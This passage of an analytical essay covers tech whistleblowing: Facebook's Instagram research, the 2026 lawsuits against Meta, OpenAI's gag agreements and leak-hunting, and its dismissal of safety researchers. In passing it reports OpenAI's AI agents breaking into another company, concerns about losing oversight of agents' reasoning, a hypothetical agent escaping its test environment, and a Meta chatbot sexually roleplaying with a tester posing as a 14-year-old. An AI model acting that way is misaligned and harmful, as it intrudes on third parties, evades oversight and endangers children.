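If a reporter finds out who saw a dated internal presentation, it can establish that managers had been told of a harm, which an outside test cannot do. Internal documents may also show which remedies staff proposed and why managers rejected them.

Whether managers knew about a harm matters legally. A company that sells a harmful product may have been careless or just unlucky, but if its managers had read a study of the harm and then told the public there was none, they may have deceived their customers, which consumer-protection laws forbid.

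An internal document is direct evidence only of what its author believed. The author may have been junior or mistaken, and a later study may have reached the opposite result. A leaked study of harm can therefore be good evidence that a company was warned but weak evidence that the warning was correct. The dispute over Facebook's research on teenagers was largely about this distinction.

### How Haugen copied the research

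Haugen was a whistleblower, an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, an outside body or the press. She joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager and worked on political misinformation. Jeff Horwitz, a technology reporter at the *Journal*, contacted her, and she replied on the day Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity, the team that dealt with such problems. They first met in early December 2020 on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to Deccan Herald. She liked that he had written about Facebook's role in spreading violent Hindu nationalism in India.

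Frances Haugen was working remotely because of the pandemic. Business Report's *This is how Facebook whistle-blower Frances Haugen took documents from Facebook*, citing her lawyers, explains that she opened documents on Facebook's internal social network and photographed them. Staff could read documents from far beyond their own projects. Haugen had never worked on Instagram, which Facebook owns, but she found slides that its leaders had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive.

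*Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect* (Hendrix, 2022) is a transcript of a public conversation in which the two described their work together. Haugen learned after moving to Puerto Rico that Facebook did not let staff work from there, so she had about a month to return or resign. She chose to resign, and Horwitz joined her for part of that time while she searched for more documents. Almost every morning, she expected Facebook to catch her.

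Horwitz said he could never tell Haugen he wanted her to do a particular thing, because the *Journal* would have considered it inappropriate. He also admitted that he was "pushing" her, and she said his questions helped her see what the public wanted to know. Asking a source what evidence exists is hard to separate from asking her to fetch it. The files were therefore a selection, shaped by what one employee and one reporter thought important.

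Haugen tried to gather a large selection of documents, telling the television programme *60 Minutes* that she needed enough material "that no one can question that this is real" (Snopes, 2021). She also had a possible financial interest, since she filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. Under federal law, she could receive 10 to 30 per cent of any penalty that resulted.

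Haugen told Horwitz that the disclosures were "not about teenage mental health" but about countries where Facebook is effectively the internet and where, she believed, its neglect could lead to millions of deaths. She did not get the coverage she most wanted for this issue, and American politicians and courts were more interested in teenagers' mental health.

### From one newspaper to many

Haugen had expected the first stories within about six weeks, but the *Journal* took four months. For the Instagram story, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) compared the internal slides with executives' public statements. They spoke to former staff, teenagers and outside psychologists, and presented the findings to Facebook. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, gave them an interview, and the company made two of its researchers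 available.

In October 2021, other newsrooms began publishing stories from the same material as the Facebook Papers. A consortium of 17 American news organisations reviewed redacted copies that Haugen's lawyers had given Congress, according to CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) explained that a separate European group had the same documents and that each newsroom did its own reporting. *The Washington Post*, for example, obtained further documents and interviewed dozens of current and former employees. Gizmodo put the collection at more than 1,300 documents.

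Sharing the files let reporters with different expertise read them and reduced the *Journal*'s control over how the public understood them. But because all 17 newsrooms began with documents that the same person had chosen, their reports were not independent confirmations.

### What the Instagram research found

Facebook's researchers had studied teenagers on Instagram for about three years. They ran focus groups, online surveys and diary studies in 2019 and 2020. In 2021 they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to Facebook's records of how long each person had used Instagram and what they had seen there. Wells and colleagues reported these results from several of the studies:

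| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies | Instagram made them feel worse | 32% |
| Teenage users in the US and UK who felt unattractive | The feeling began on Instagram | More than 40% |
| Teenage users in the US and UK who felt "not good enough" | The feeling began on Instagram | About 25% |
| British teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts | They traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram | 13% |
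| American teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts | They traced the desire to kill themselves to Instagram | 6% |
| American teenage boys | Instagram made them feel worse about themselves | 14% |

Every row except the last describes teenagers who already had the problem in question. If half of all girls felt bad about their bodies, for example, 32 per cent of that half would be 16 per cent of all girls. One of Facebook's slides left out this condition and read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The *Journal* quoted the slide but added that the slide summarised research on girls who experienced such issues.

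The article also described Project Daisy, a pilot in which Facebook hid counts of "likes" because teenagers had said in focus groups that the counts made them anxious. The pilot produced no measurable change in overall well-being. Facebook still offered all users the option to hide the counts in May 2021, after executives argued to Zuckerberg that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Mosseri said publicly at the time that the feature changed little about how people felt, but no outside test of Instagram could have uncovered the executives' reasoning.

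### How far Facebook's reply holds

According to *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*, Facebook said it was "simply not accurate" that the research showed Instagram was toxic for teenage girls. Facebook published two of the slide decks with its own annotations. Its researchers had already told the *Journal* that some samples were small and that the causes of some findings were unclear. Mosseri had questioned research that relies on self-reports, because studies have found that people misjudge how much time they spend on social media.

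These are good objections to a causal claim. A girl who says Instagram made her feel worse may be right, but she can't know how she would have felt without it. The surveys therefore can't establish causation, and "toxic" was too strong a word for their results. The experiment was better designed to test cause and effect, and it found no benefit from hiding likes.

The complaint about small samples is weaker because it doesn't apply to the 2021 surveys. The complaint about selective quotation is partly fair. The headline and opening concentrated on harm, but the article also reported that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others, and that the app's usefulness could outweigh those effects. Facebook's release of its two decks confirmed that they were genuine. The *Journal* then published both, along with four more documents, so readers could judge the selection.

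None of the objections rebuts the charge that Facebook withheld its findings from people who asked for them. Top executives had reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. In March 2021 he told Congress that the research he had seen suggested connecting with others through social apps could have mental-health benefits. In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked for Facebook's internal studies on young people's mental health. Facebook sent six pages that did not include the studies and said it was not aware of a consensus about how much screen time was too much. If the research was too weak to rely on, Facebook could have handed it over and explained its weaknesses.

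### Separate rules for prominent users

The *Journal* also revealed XCheck, a programme that gave celebrities, politicians and other prominent users exceptions to Facebook's rules. The encyclopaedia article *2021 Facebook leak* notes that Facebook had previously claimed the rules applied equally to everyone. According to NPR (2021), the documents suggest that Facebook created XCheck largely to avoid a public relations backlash from such users. The company had defended leaving up politicians' misleading statements on the more principled ground that the public should know what politicians think.

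The documents showed that Facebook had a deliberate programme for keeping famous people's posts online, a finding that did not depend on surveys or claims about cause and effect. An outsider might have noticed that these posts stayed up, but could easily have put that down to error or a generous view of free speech. After the report, Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review its content decisions, said it would examine the programme.

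### Congress, Instagram Kids and the states

Mosseri told the *Journal* that Facebook was still working on a version of Instagram for children under 13. The company paused the project within two weeks of the article. State attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, had objected to the project months earlier without stopping it, so the reporting was probably the main reason for the pause.

At the end of September, a Senate subcommittee questioned Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety. The Wall Street Journal wrote that its Instagram article had prompted the hearing. The Journal had an interest in saying so, but the order of events supports its claim, since the senators had asked for the research in August and received nothing. Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October and testified to the Senate two days later.

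Davis told Congress that she disagreed with calling Facebook's products addictive, and Mosseri later testified that he did not believe the research suggested they were. The states eventually cited both answers as examples of deception.

A bipartisan group of attorneys general began a nationwide investigation of the company in 2021. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) says the investigation followed newspaper reports, first by the *Journal*, of what the company knew about Instagram and teenage girls. In 2023 a coalition of 42 attorneys general sued the company, by then renamed Meta, with 33 of the states filing jointly in federal court, according to the Washington State Attorney General. They alleged that Meta had designed features that encouraged compulsive use by children and had misled the public about the harm.

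### The court cases of 2026

Two juries reached verdicts against Meta in March 2026. One, in New Mexico, found on 24 March that the company had violated the state's consumer-protection law thousands of times and set a penalty of $375 million. AP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reported allegations that Meta hid information about child sexual exploitation as well as mental health. The jury heard 40 witnesses, including former employees turned whistleblowers, and reviewed hundreds of documents, reports and emails, according to Newsmax's *N.M. Jury Finds Meta Liable for Endangering Children* (2026). A judge later ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million.

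On 25 March a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had contributed to her depression and suicidal thoughts. Meta was responsible for 70 per cent of the award. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reported that the jurors found both companies had designed their products negligently and had known of the risk to minors without adequately warning users. Zuckerberg and Mosseri both testified. The case concerned the design of the apps because American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". It is contesting both outcomes.

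The states' federal case came closest to the subject of the *Journal*'s article. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to decide it in Meta's favour without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes employees who called Instagram "a drug" and wrote that addiction was common on it. It also quotes Zuckerberg, who agreed under oath that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users. At that stage a judge must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing the motion, so the order establishes only that a jury could have believed the states.

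The child safety trial against Meta opened on 18 August. The states relied heavily on internal messages and studies, according to NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026). One 2016 email described "teen time spent" as Instagram's overall goal. Meta's lawyer told the jury that the company worked to make its apps safer and that the dispute was partly over how it talked about improving them.

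Eight days later the two sides settled, and Meta continued to deny wrongdoing. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. Meta said it would release about $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopted similar protections and made matching payments. Even the full $17 billion would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

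The changes to the apps may matter more to teenagers. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either one. Meta must also hide like counts from them, although its own pilot found no gain in overall well-being from hiding them. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved the deal on the day the parties announced it.

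### What came from the leak and what came from the courts

By 2026 the states had far better evidence than Haugen's photographs. Parties to an American lawsuit can compel each other to hand over documents and can question witnesses under oath before trial. Zuckerberg's testimony came from that process, and a 2023 Instagram presentation that the judge cited must have come from it too, because Haugen had left Facebook two years earlier.

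The two bodies of evidence overlap, since the judge also cited a presentation called "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive", the title of one of the *Journal*'s main sources in 2021. Once the title was public, lawyers could ask for that study by name and for the emails in which managers discussed it. Haugen made a similar point when she told Horwitz that only people inside a company know which questions to ask about an opaque system.

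The reporting therefore deserves substantial credit for the states' investigation and much less for its result. Attorneys general were already worried about Instagram and children before September 2021 and might have investigated eventually. The leak gave them a specific allegation that became central to their case, that Meta's public statements contradicted its private research. The connection to the verdicts in New Mexico and Los Angeles is looser, because those cases also involved subjects and evidence that the *Journal*'s article did not cover.

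### When research becomes evidence

Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to exclude internal studies that showed risks on its platforms. She refused because the studies were relevant to the alleged misstatements, according to the Daily Journal. Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it gives companies a perverse incentive not to study the harm they cause, since their findings can be used as evidence against them.

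Allegations about Meta's virtual-reality research suggest that the company may have restricted internal studies after the 2021 leak. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Meta had suppressed research into possible risks to children on its virtual-reality devices and apps. *AI Companions & Harms to Children*, by Nguyen, Meyer and Levine, cites that report alongside one by Reuters on Meta's rules for chatbots. Current and former employees had told Congress that Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block such studies after the leak. Meta called the allegations a false narrative stitched together from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

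Both accounts could be true, since a company can approve many studies and still block the awkward ones. A count of approved projects doesn't show which questions the lawyers removed. But the court record shows that Meta continued at least some research on harm. In the 2023 presentation, 56 per cent of the teenagers surveyed said they had difficulty managing their time on social media.

The same presentation suggests why the research continued. Teenagers who said social media interfered with their lives were about twice as likely to delete Instagram, so Meta was losing users because of the problem. A company has a much stronger commercial reason to study harm that drives customers away than harm that doesn't. Ignorance is also an incomplete legal defence, because a negligence claim can succeed against a company that should have known of a danger.

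Taking some of the choice away from the company could weaken the incentive. The settlement gives an independent auditor broad access to information and the right to raise concerns with the attorneys general. IAPP reports that Meta will also establish an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. That should help outside scientists, although people who consent may differ from those who refuse. Nguyen and colleagues propose going further by legally requiring companies to assess risks to children regularly and share the results with auditors and government. Companies could then no longer protect themselves by skipping the research, although they could still design studies unlikely to find anything.

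## Contracts that silence staff: OpenAI's exit agreements and what followed

A company's internal research reaches the press only if someone who has seen it is willing to talk, and some companies pay departing staff to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the news site Vox, reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, instead told departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned.

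### What a leaver stood to lose

A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, forbids the signer to reveal confidential information, such as the design of a product. A non-disparagement agreement forbids the signer to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. OpenAI's exit papers included both. Piper explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024) that the restrictions lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement existed breached it.

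OpenAI could press people to sign because it paid them largely in equity, or ownership stakes in the company. Employees usually earn equity in stages as they work, a process called vesting. They think of the vested portion as theirs, like salary already paid.

Suppose an engineer receives $2 million in equity that vests evenly over four years, and she resigns after three. She has earned $1.5 million and gives up the rest. A company that wanted her silence would normally have to offer her something extra, which she could turn down and be no worse off. Under OpenAI's exit terms, however, she could lose all of the $1.5 million she had already earned if she refused to sign the agreement, or if she signed it and later criticised the company.

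Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as AI approached human ability. He refused to sign the exit agreement, and at the time he believed this had cost him his equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the value of that equity at nearly $2 million.

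Piper's story appeared on 17 May, the same week the two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, at first wrote only "I resigned." Outsiders had spent days guessing why the two had left, and the exit agreement explained why so few former employees would help them find out.

### Who signed the papers

OpenAI did not comment before publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources told her this would be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

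The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never used it and that he "did not know this was happening".

Documents could test that last claim. On 22 May Vox published a second story by Piper, based on hundreds of leaked pages, which showed who had signed what:

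- Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that gave leavers 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity.
- Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret agreement itself.
- Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, dated 10 April 2023. They allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity of anyone who missed the 60-day deadline, to reduce a dismissed employee's equity to zero, and to decide who could sell.

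Altman's signature made his claim of ignorance hard to accept without further explanation, though he may not have read the clauses, since chief executives sign long legal documents that other people have drafted. When Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices. Markov could have heard what Altman told staff, but by the time of his statement he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

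The leaked papers also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases the exit documents expired after seven days, too little time to get a lawyer's advice on a lifelong promise. When one employee asked for another week, the company replied that it required a signature within seven days. Another, who asked for two, learned that not signing "could impact your equity".

A third leaver did consult a lawyer. OpenAI then told him that he could not take part in future share sales unless he signed, instead of threatening to cancel his equity. Because OpenAI is a private company, its staff can sell shares only in the occasional sales it arranges. If excluded from them, the engineer in the example above would still own equity worth $1.5 million but might never be able to sell it. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity could therefore be accurate even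 though the threat to leavers was real. OpenAI told Vox that former staff had always been eligible to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it did not expect this to change.

### The release of former staff

Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on the day of the second story, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI wrote to former employees. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that the company promised not to cancel any vested equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms people had signed. It also removed those terms from its standard exit papers.

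The release did not cover agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was freeing "a majority" of past employees. Outsiders could not count the rest, because anyone still under the agreement might be forbidden to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online essay, pointed out that few people had publicly confirmed their release. It compared the problem to that of internet companies that receive secret warrants for customer data. Some of these companies post a notice that they have never received such a warrant, and remove it if they do. Similarly, a former employee can announce that she is free to criticise OpenAI, and readers can consider whether those who make no such announcement are still bound.

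The reporting probably determined when OpenAI dropped the clause and how far the change went. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier, so some change may have been on the way. But OpenAI's representatives had still been pressing departing employees to sign that spring, and its concessions grew with the coverage. After the first story it promised not to cancel equity, and after the second it released most of the people it had already bound. No court or regulator had intervened. The most likely source of pressure was OpenAI's own workforce, which held much of its pay in equity and had just learned that it could be cancelled.

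### How silence misleads a reporter

A non-disparagement clause biases the sample of people a reporter can interview, which harms reporting more than the loss of a few quotations. If she calls ten former employees and none complains, they may have nothing to complain about, or they may all have signed. When the contract is secret, she doesn't know to ask about it. That leaves people with kind things to say, those who gave up the money, and current staff willing to risk their jobs.

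In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an open letter calling for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sherwood News wrote that anyone hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this.

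Sherwood News suggested that the contracts might explain why the charges were so thin. The signatories may instead have had little past misconduct to report and mostly feared what would come later. Their own statement that whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal, gives this explanation some support. Outsiders have no good way to choose between the two explanations while the contracts remain in force.

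### The same clause at Google and Meta

Google DeepMind also had a lifelong clause in some British contracts. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, the clause became public on 21 October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over Google's military work, described it to the BBC. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also left, posted its text from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Some of their former colleagues then checked their own contracts and found the same clause.

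On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. By 3 November Google had stopped applying it to new recruits after they leave, but had not amended existing contracts. Kirsch says he had complained formally in September without result. If he is right, publicity led to changes in under two weeks after the internal procedure had failed to.

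Meta enforced such a promise against Sarah Wynn-Williams, who was Facebook's director of global public policy until the company dismissed her in 2017. The Czech business site CzechCrunch reports in *Šířila Facebook po světě, pak popsala temnou stránku Zuckerberga* that she was to receive $780,000 in return for a promise not to disparage the company. In March 2025 Meta learned that she was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses it of developing censorship tools for China and of harming teenagers. Meta went to an arbitrator, a private judge whose authority came from the agreement, and obtained an interim order that forbids her to promote the book.

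She faces a penalty of up to $50,000 for each breach, according to TechRadar's *She sat in silence as others discussed her "hostage situation"* (2026). Meta says the book contains false claims and that the company is entitled to hold her to terms she accepted. Meta's position is stronger than OpenAI's was in one respect, because it offered money for her silence instead of threatening pay she had already earned. But readers, who had no part in the agreement, lose whatever she would have told them.

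The publisher can still sell the memoir, but the order stops interviewers from questioning Wynn-Williams about her allegations. *Why Emily Maitlis asked the Facebook whistleblower to leave* (Baggs and Maitlis, 2026) describes an interview in which Maitlis sent Wynn-Williams out of the studio before discussing Meta's action against her. A journalist who doubts a passage in the book cannot ask her how she knows it is true or whether she kept a document to support it. Meta has called parts of the book false while preventing the interviews most likely to expose an error.

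The order affects more than the book. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which Wynn-Williams wrote that she rehearses sentences before speaking and worries about which word will bring the next legal letter. She sued in June 2026 to overturn the order. Meta called the suit an attempt to escape the arbitration she had agreed to.

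In November she gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and called for AI staff to be protected from such contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*, quotes her remark that parliaments, the press and the law are "outside the building".

### Searching for leakers

A company can also try to identify staff who leak information. In 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI does this with a special version of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team feeds it to the system, which can search company documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The system finds the files or channels that contain the published facts and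 lists who had access to them.

Suppose an article contains three facts. The first was in a file that 800 employees could open, the second in a file that 300 could open, and the third in a channel that 90 could read. If only 12 people had access to all three, the security team has a short list of people to question. The list may be wrong, because two people may each have supplied part of the story, or the source may have heard it from a colleague. A reporter can lengthen the list by leaving out details that few people knew, but the article will then be vaguer and easier for the company to deny.

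The Information's account came from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. The method may still deter employees who have read about it, since they do not know how well it works.

When many employees can read a document, it is harder to identify the one who leaked it. Frances Haugen benefited from this at Facebook. AI companies now have reasons unrelated to the press to restrict access, but the restrictions will also make leakers easier to find.

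### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. According to a summary of the report by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, OpenAI had told employees that the three shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It did not name the organisation or describe the information. A spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

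The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, gave their side a week later. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR had investigated an incident in July in which OpenAI's AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a series of actions, broke into another company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally and without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

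Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. He had been working with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring. In a joint letter quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible to her, and had reported it within minutes.

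OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that the breach went beyond what the letter described and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

The public cannot verify either version. Employers often have good reason to keep personnel matters private, but OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, so the public has only the company's word for it. The researchers have an interest in how people see their departure, and Korbak's view of the real motive is an inference. A congressman's remark that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers" went further than the evidence, since the three say that they did their jobs, which is different from saying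 they exposed wrongdoing.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, which Koch (2026) wrote with two fellow campaigners, points to the timing of the dismissals. They became public two days after OpenAI's president signed a voluntary accord, on 29 September, that committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch helps whistleblowers for a living and is hardly neutral, but the conflict he describes is real. An outside evaluator needs staff who will answer its questions candidly. If OpenAI's employees don't know what the three dismissed employees did wrong, they can't tell which conversations are safe, and the cautious response is to have fewer of them. Reporters would lose too, because evaluators' published findings are one of their few detailed sources on what happens inside a laboratory.

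### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually specify who may speak, what they may disclose and whom they may tell. The main measures that affect AI staff in the United States and Britain differ on all three.

| | Status in late 2026 | Who has protection | What they may disclose | Does it cover telling a reporter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Staff of advanced AI developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | No. It covers the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act |
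| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Before Congress | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No. It covers regulators, law enforcement, Congress and people in authority at the company |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (UK) | In force | Workers | Crimes, legal breaches, dangers to health and safety, and similar failures | Sometimes, under strict conditions |
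| Changes to UK law on NDAs | Due in January 2027 | Workers, over harassment and discrimination; victims of crime | Harassment, discrimination and criminal conduct | Yes, but not about AI risks as such |

Sayidali and colleagues note that SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An engineer's concern that a chatbot is driving a few users towards suicide would probably not meet that threshold, even if the engineer were one of the safety staff the law covers.

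The federal bill requires a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of victims. Federal law has long used that standard for government employees. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, argue that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November.

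The British proposal covers a much narrower range of subjects. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in November that the government would bring its limits on NDAs forward to January, according to LBC's *Burnham calls for ‘watershed moment’ as Government seeks to stop NDAs*. He said victims of crime would be able to tell their story to anyone they chose, including the media. The rule on harassment at work will apply only to new agreements, which is why Wynn-Williams asked for it to be retrospective. Even a retrospective rule would do little for an AI researcher worried about a dangerous model.

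That researcher has more to gain from the 1996 act. Section 43J cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, and a disclosure to a newspaper can qualify. The worker must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true and must not be acting for personal gain. In most cases she must also have told her employer or a regulator first, or have reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Going to the press must also have been reasonable in the circumstances, and an employee can't be sure in advance that a tribunal will agree that it was. One of Google's British staff doubted that the lifelong clause was enforceable but thought it would intimidate people anyway.

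Neither American measure would clearly have helped OpenAI's three researchers. METR is a private organisation, and neither text lists it among the recipients. The researchers might argue that OpenAI punished them for warnings they gave inside the company, which both texts can cover, but they would have to show that the dangers they described were serious enough to qualify and that the warnings led to their dismissals.

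### The case for secrecy

Lawmakers have some reason to favour disclosure to authorities over disclosure to reporters. A regulator can receive a technical secret without publishing it, which matters because AI laboratories hold secrets that foreign governments and criminals want. A regulator can also order a company to act on what it learns.

On 13 October 2026 the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A Reuters report in The Indian Express says the device was concealed in toilet paper. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company. The allegations have not been tested at trial. According to Bot Mutiny, a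 judge has since approved his release on a $1 million bond.

In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology to benefit China. In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI's Slack and took details of its GPT-4 model. A company that has been breached like this can reasonably limit who sees its code and dismiss people who share it without permission.

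Another argument for confidentiality is that researchers debate more freely when they don't expect to read their half-formed objections in a newspaper, and safety depends on that debate. OpenAI made a version of this point when it said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

These arguments support non-disclosure agreements but barely support non-disparagement agreements. An employee can say that OpenAI's managers ignored her warnings without telling a foreign intelligence service anything about how to build a model. After OpenAI dropped its standard non-disparagement clause in 2024, it still had its NDAs and trade-secret law to protect its technology.

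Secrecy can also conceal poor security. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had been warning its leaders about weak controls since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some who complained concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores. The company had begun repairs before the article, moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, and it announced more after Reuters asked for comment.

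Some disclosures are hard to classify. If a researcher discovers how an AI agent can escape from its test environment, the public has an interest in knowing that the environment is unsafe, but the details would help anyone trying to repeat the escape. Software security has a partial answer, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the company first and publishes after the company has had time to fix it. A reporter can do the same, and can establish that the flaw exists and that managers knew about it without publishing the instructions. But she needs the researcher to explain which details are dangerous, and a researcher who fears being fired for talking to outsiders is unlikely to speak to her.

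## Chatbots and vulnerable users: Meta's leaked rules and the ChatGPT suicide case

In August 2025, Reuters and *The New York Times* both reported on AI chatbots and vulnerable people. Reuters obtained a leaked copy of Meta's internal rules, which allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The *Times* reported the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, using conversations his family found after he died. The *Times* didn't need a leak, and a company can't require its customers' families to stay silent as it can its employees.

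Many people use chatbots for company as well as for information. The US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), observed that companies generally design these chatbots to communicate like a friend or confidant. Some users, especially children and teenagers, may come to trust the chatbots and form relationships with them.

### The 14-year-old test user

Jeff Horwitz, one of the reporters behind the Facebook Files, told Hendrix in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (2025) that he began investigating Meta's chatbots at *The Wall Street Journal* and took the project to Reuters. The *Journal* published its part in April 2025, which, like ProPublica's adverts, relied on testing from outside. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 and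 held hundreds of conversations with the chatbots, some of which had celebrity voices.

One tester posed as a 14-year-old girl, and a chatbot with the voice of the wrestler John Cena took part in a graphic sexual scenario with the tester. Reuters later credited Horwitz with registering an account to a fictitious 14-year-old, but neither of its August stories mentions such an account. The exchange that officials later quoted came from the *Journal*.

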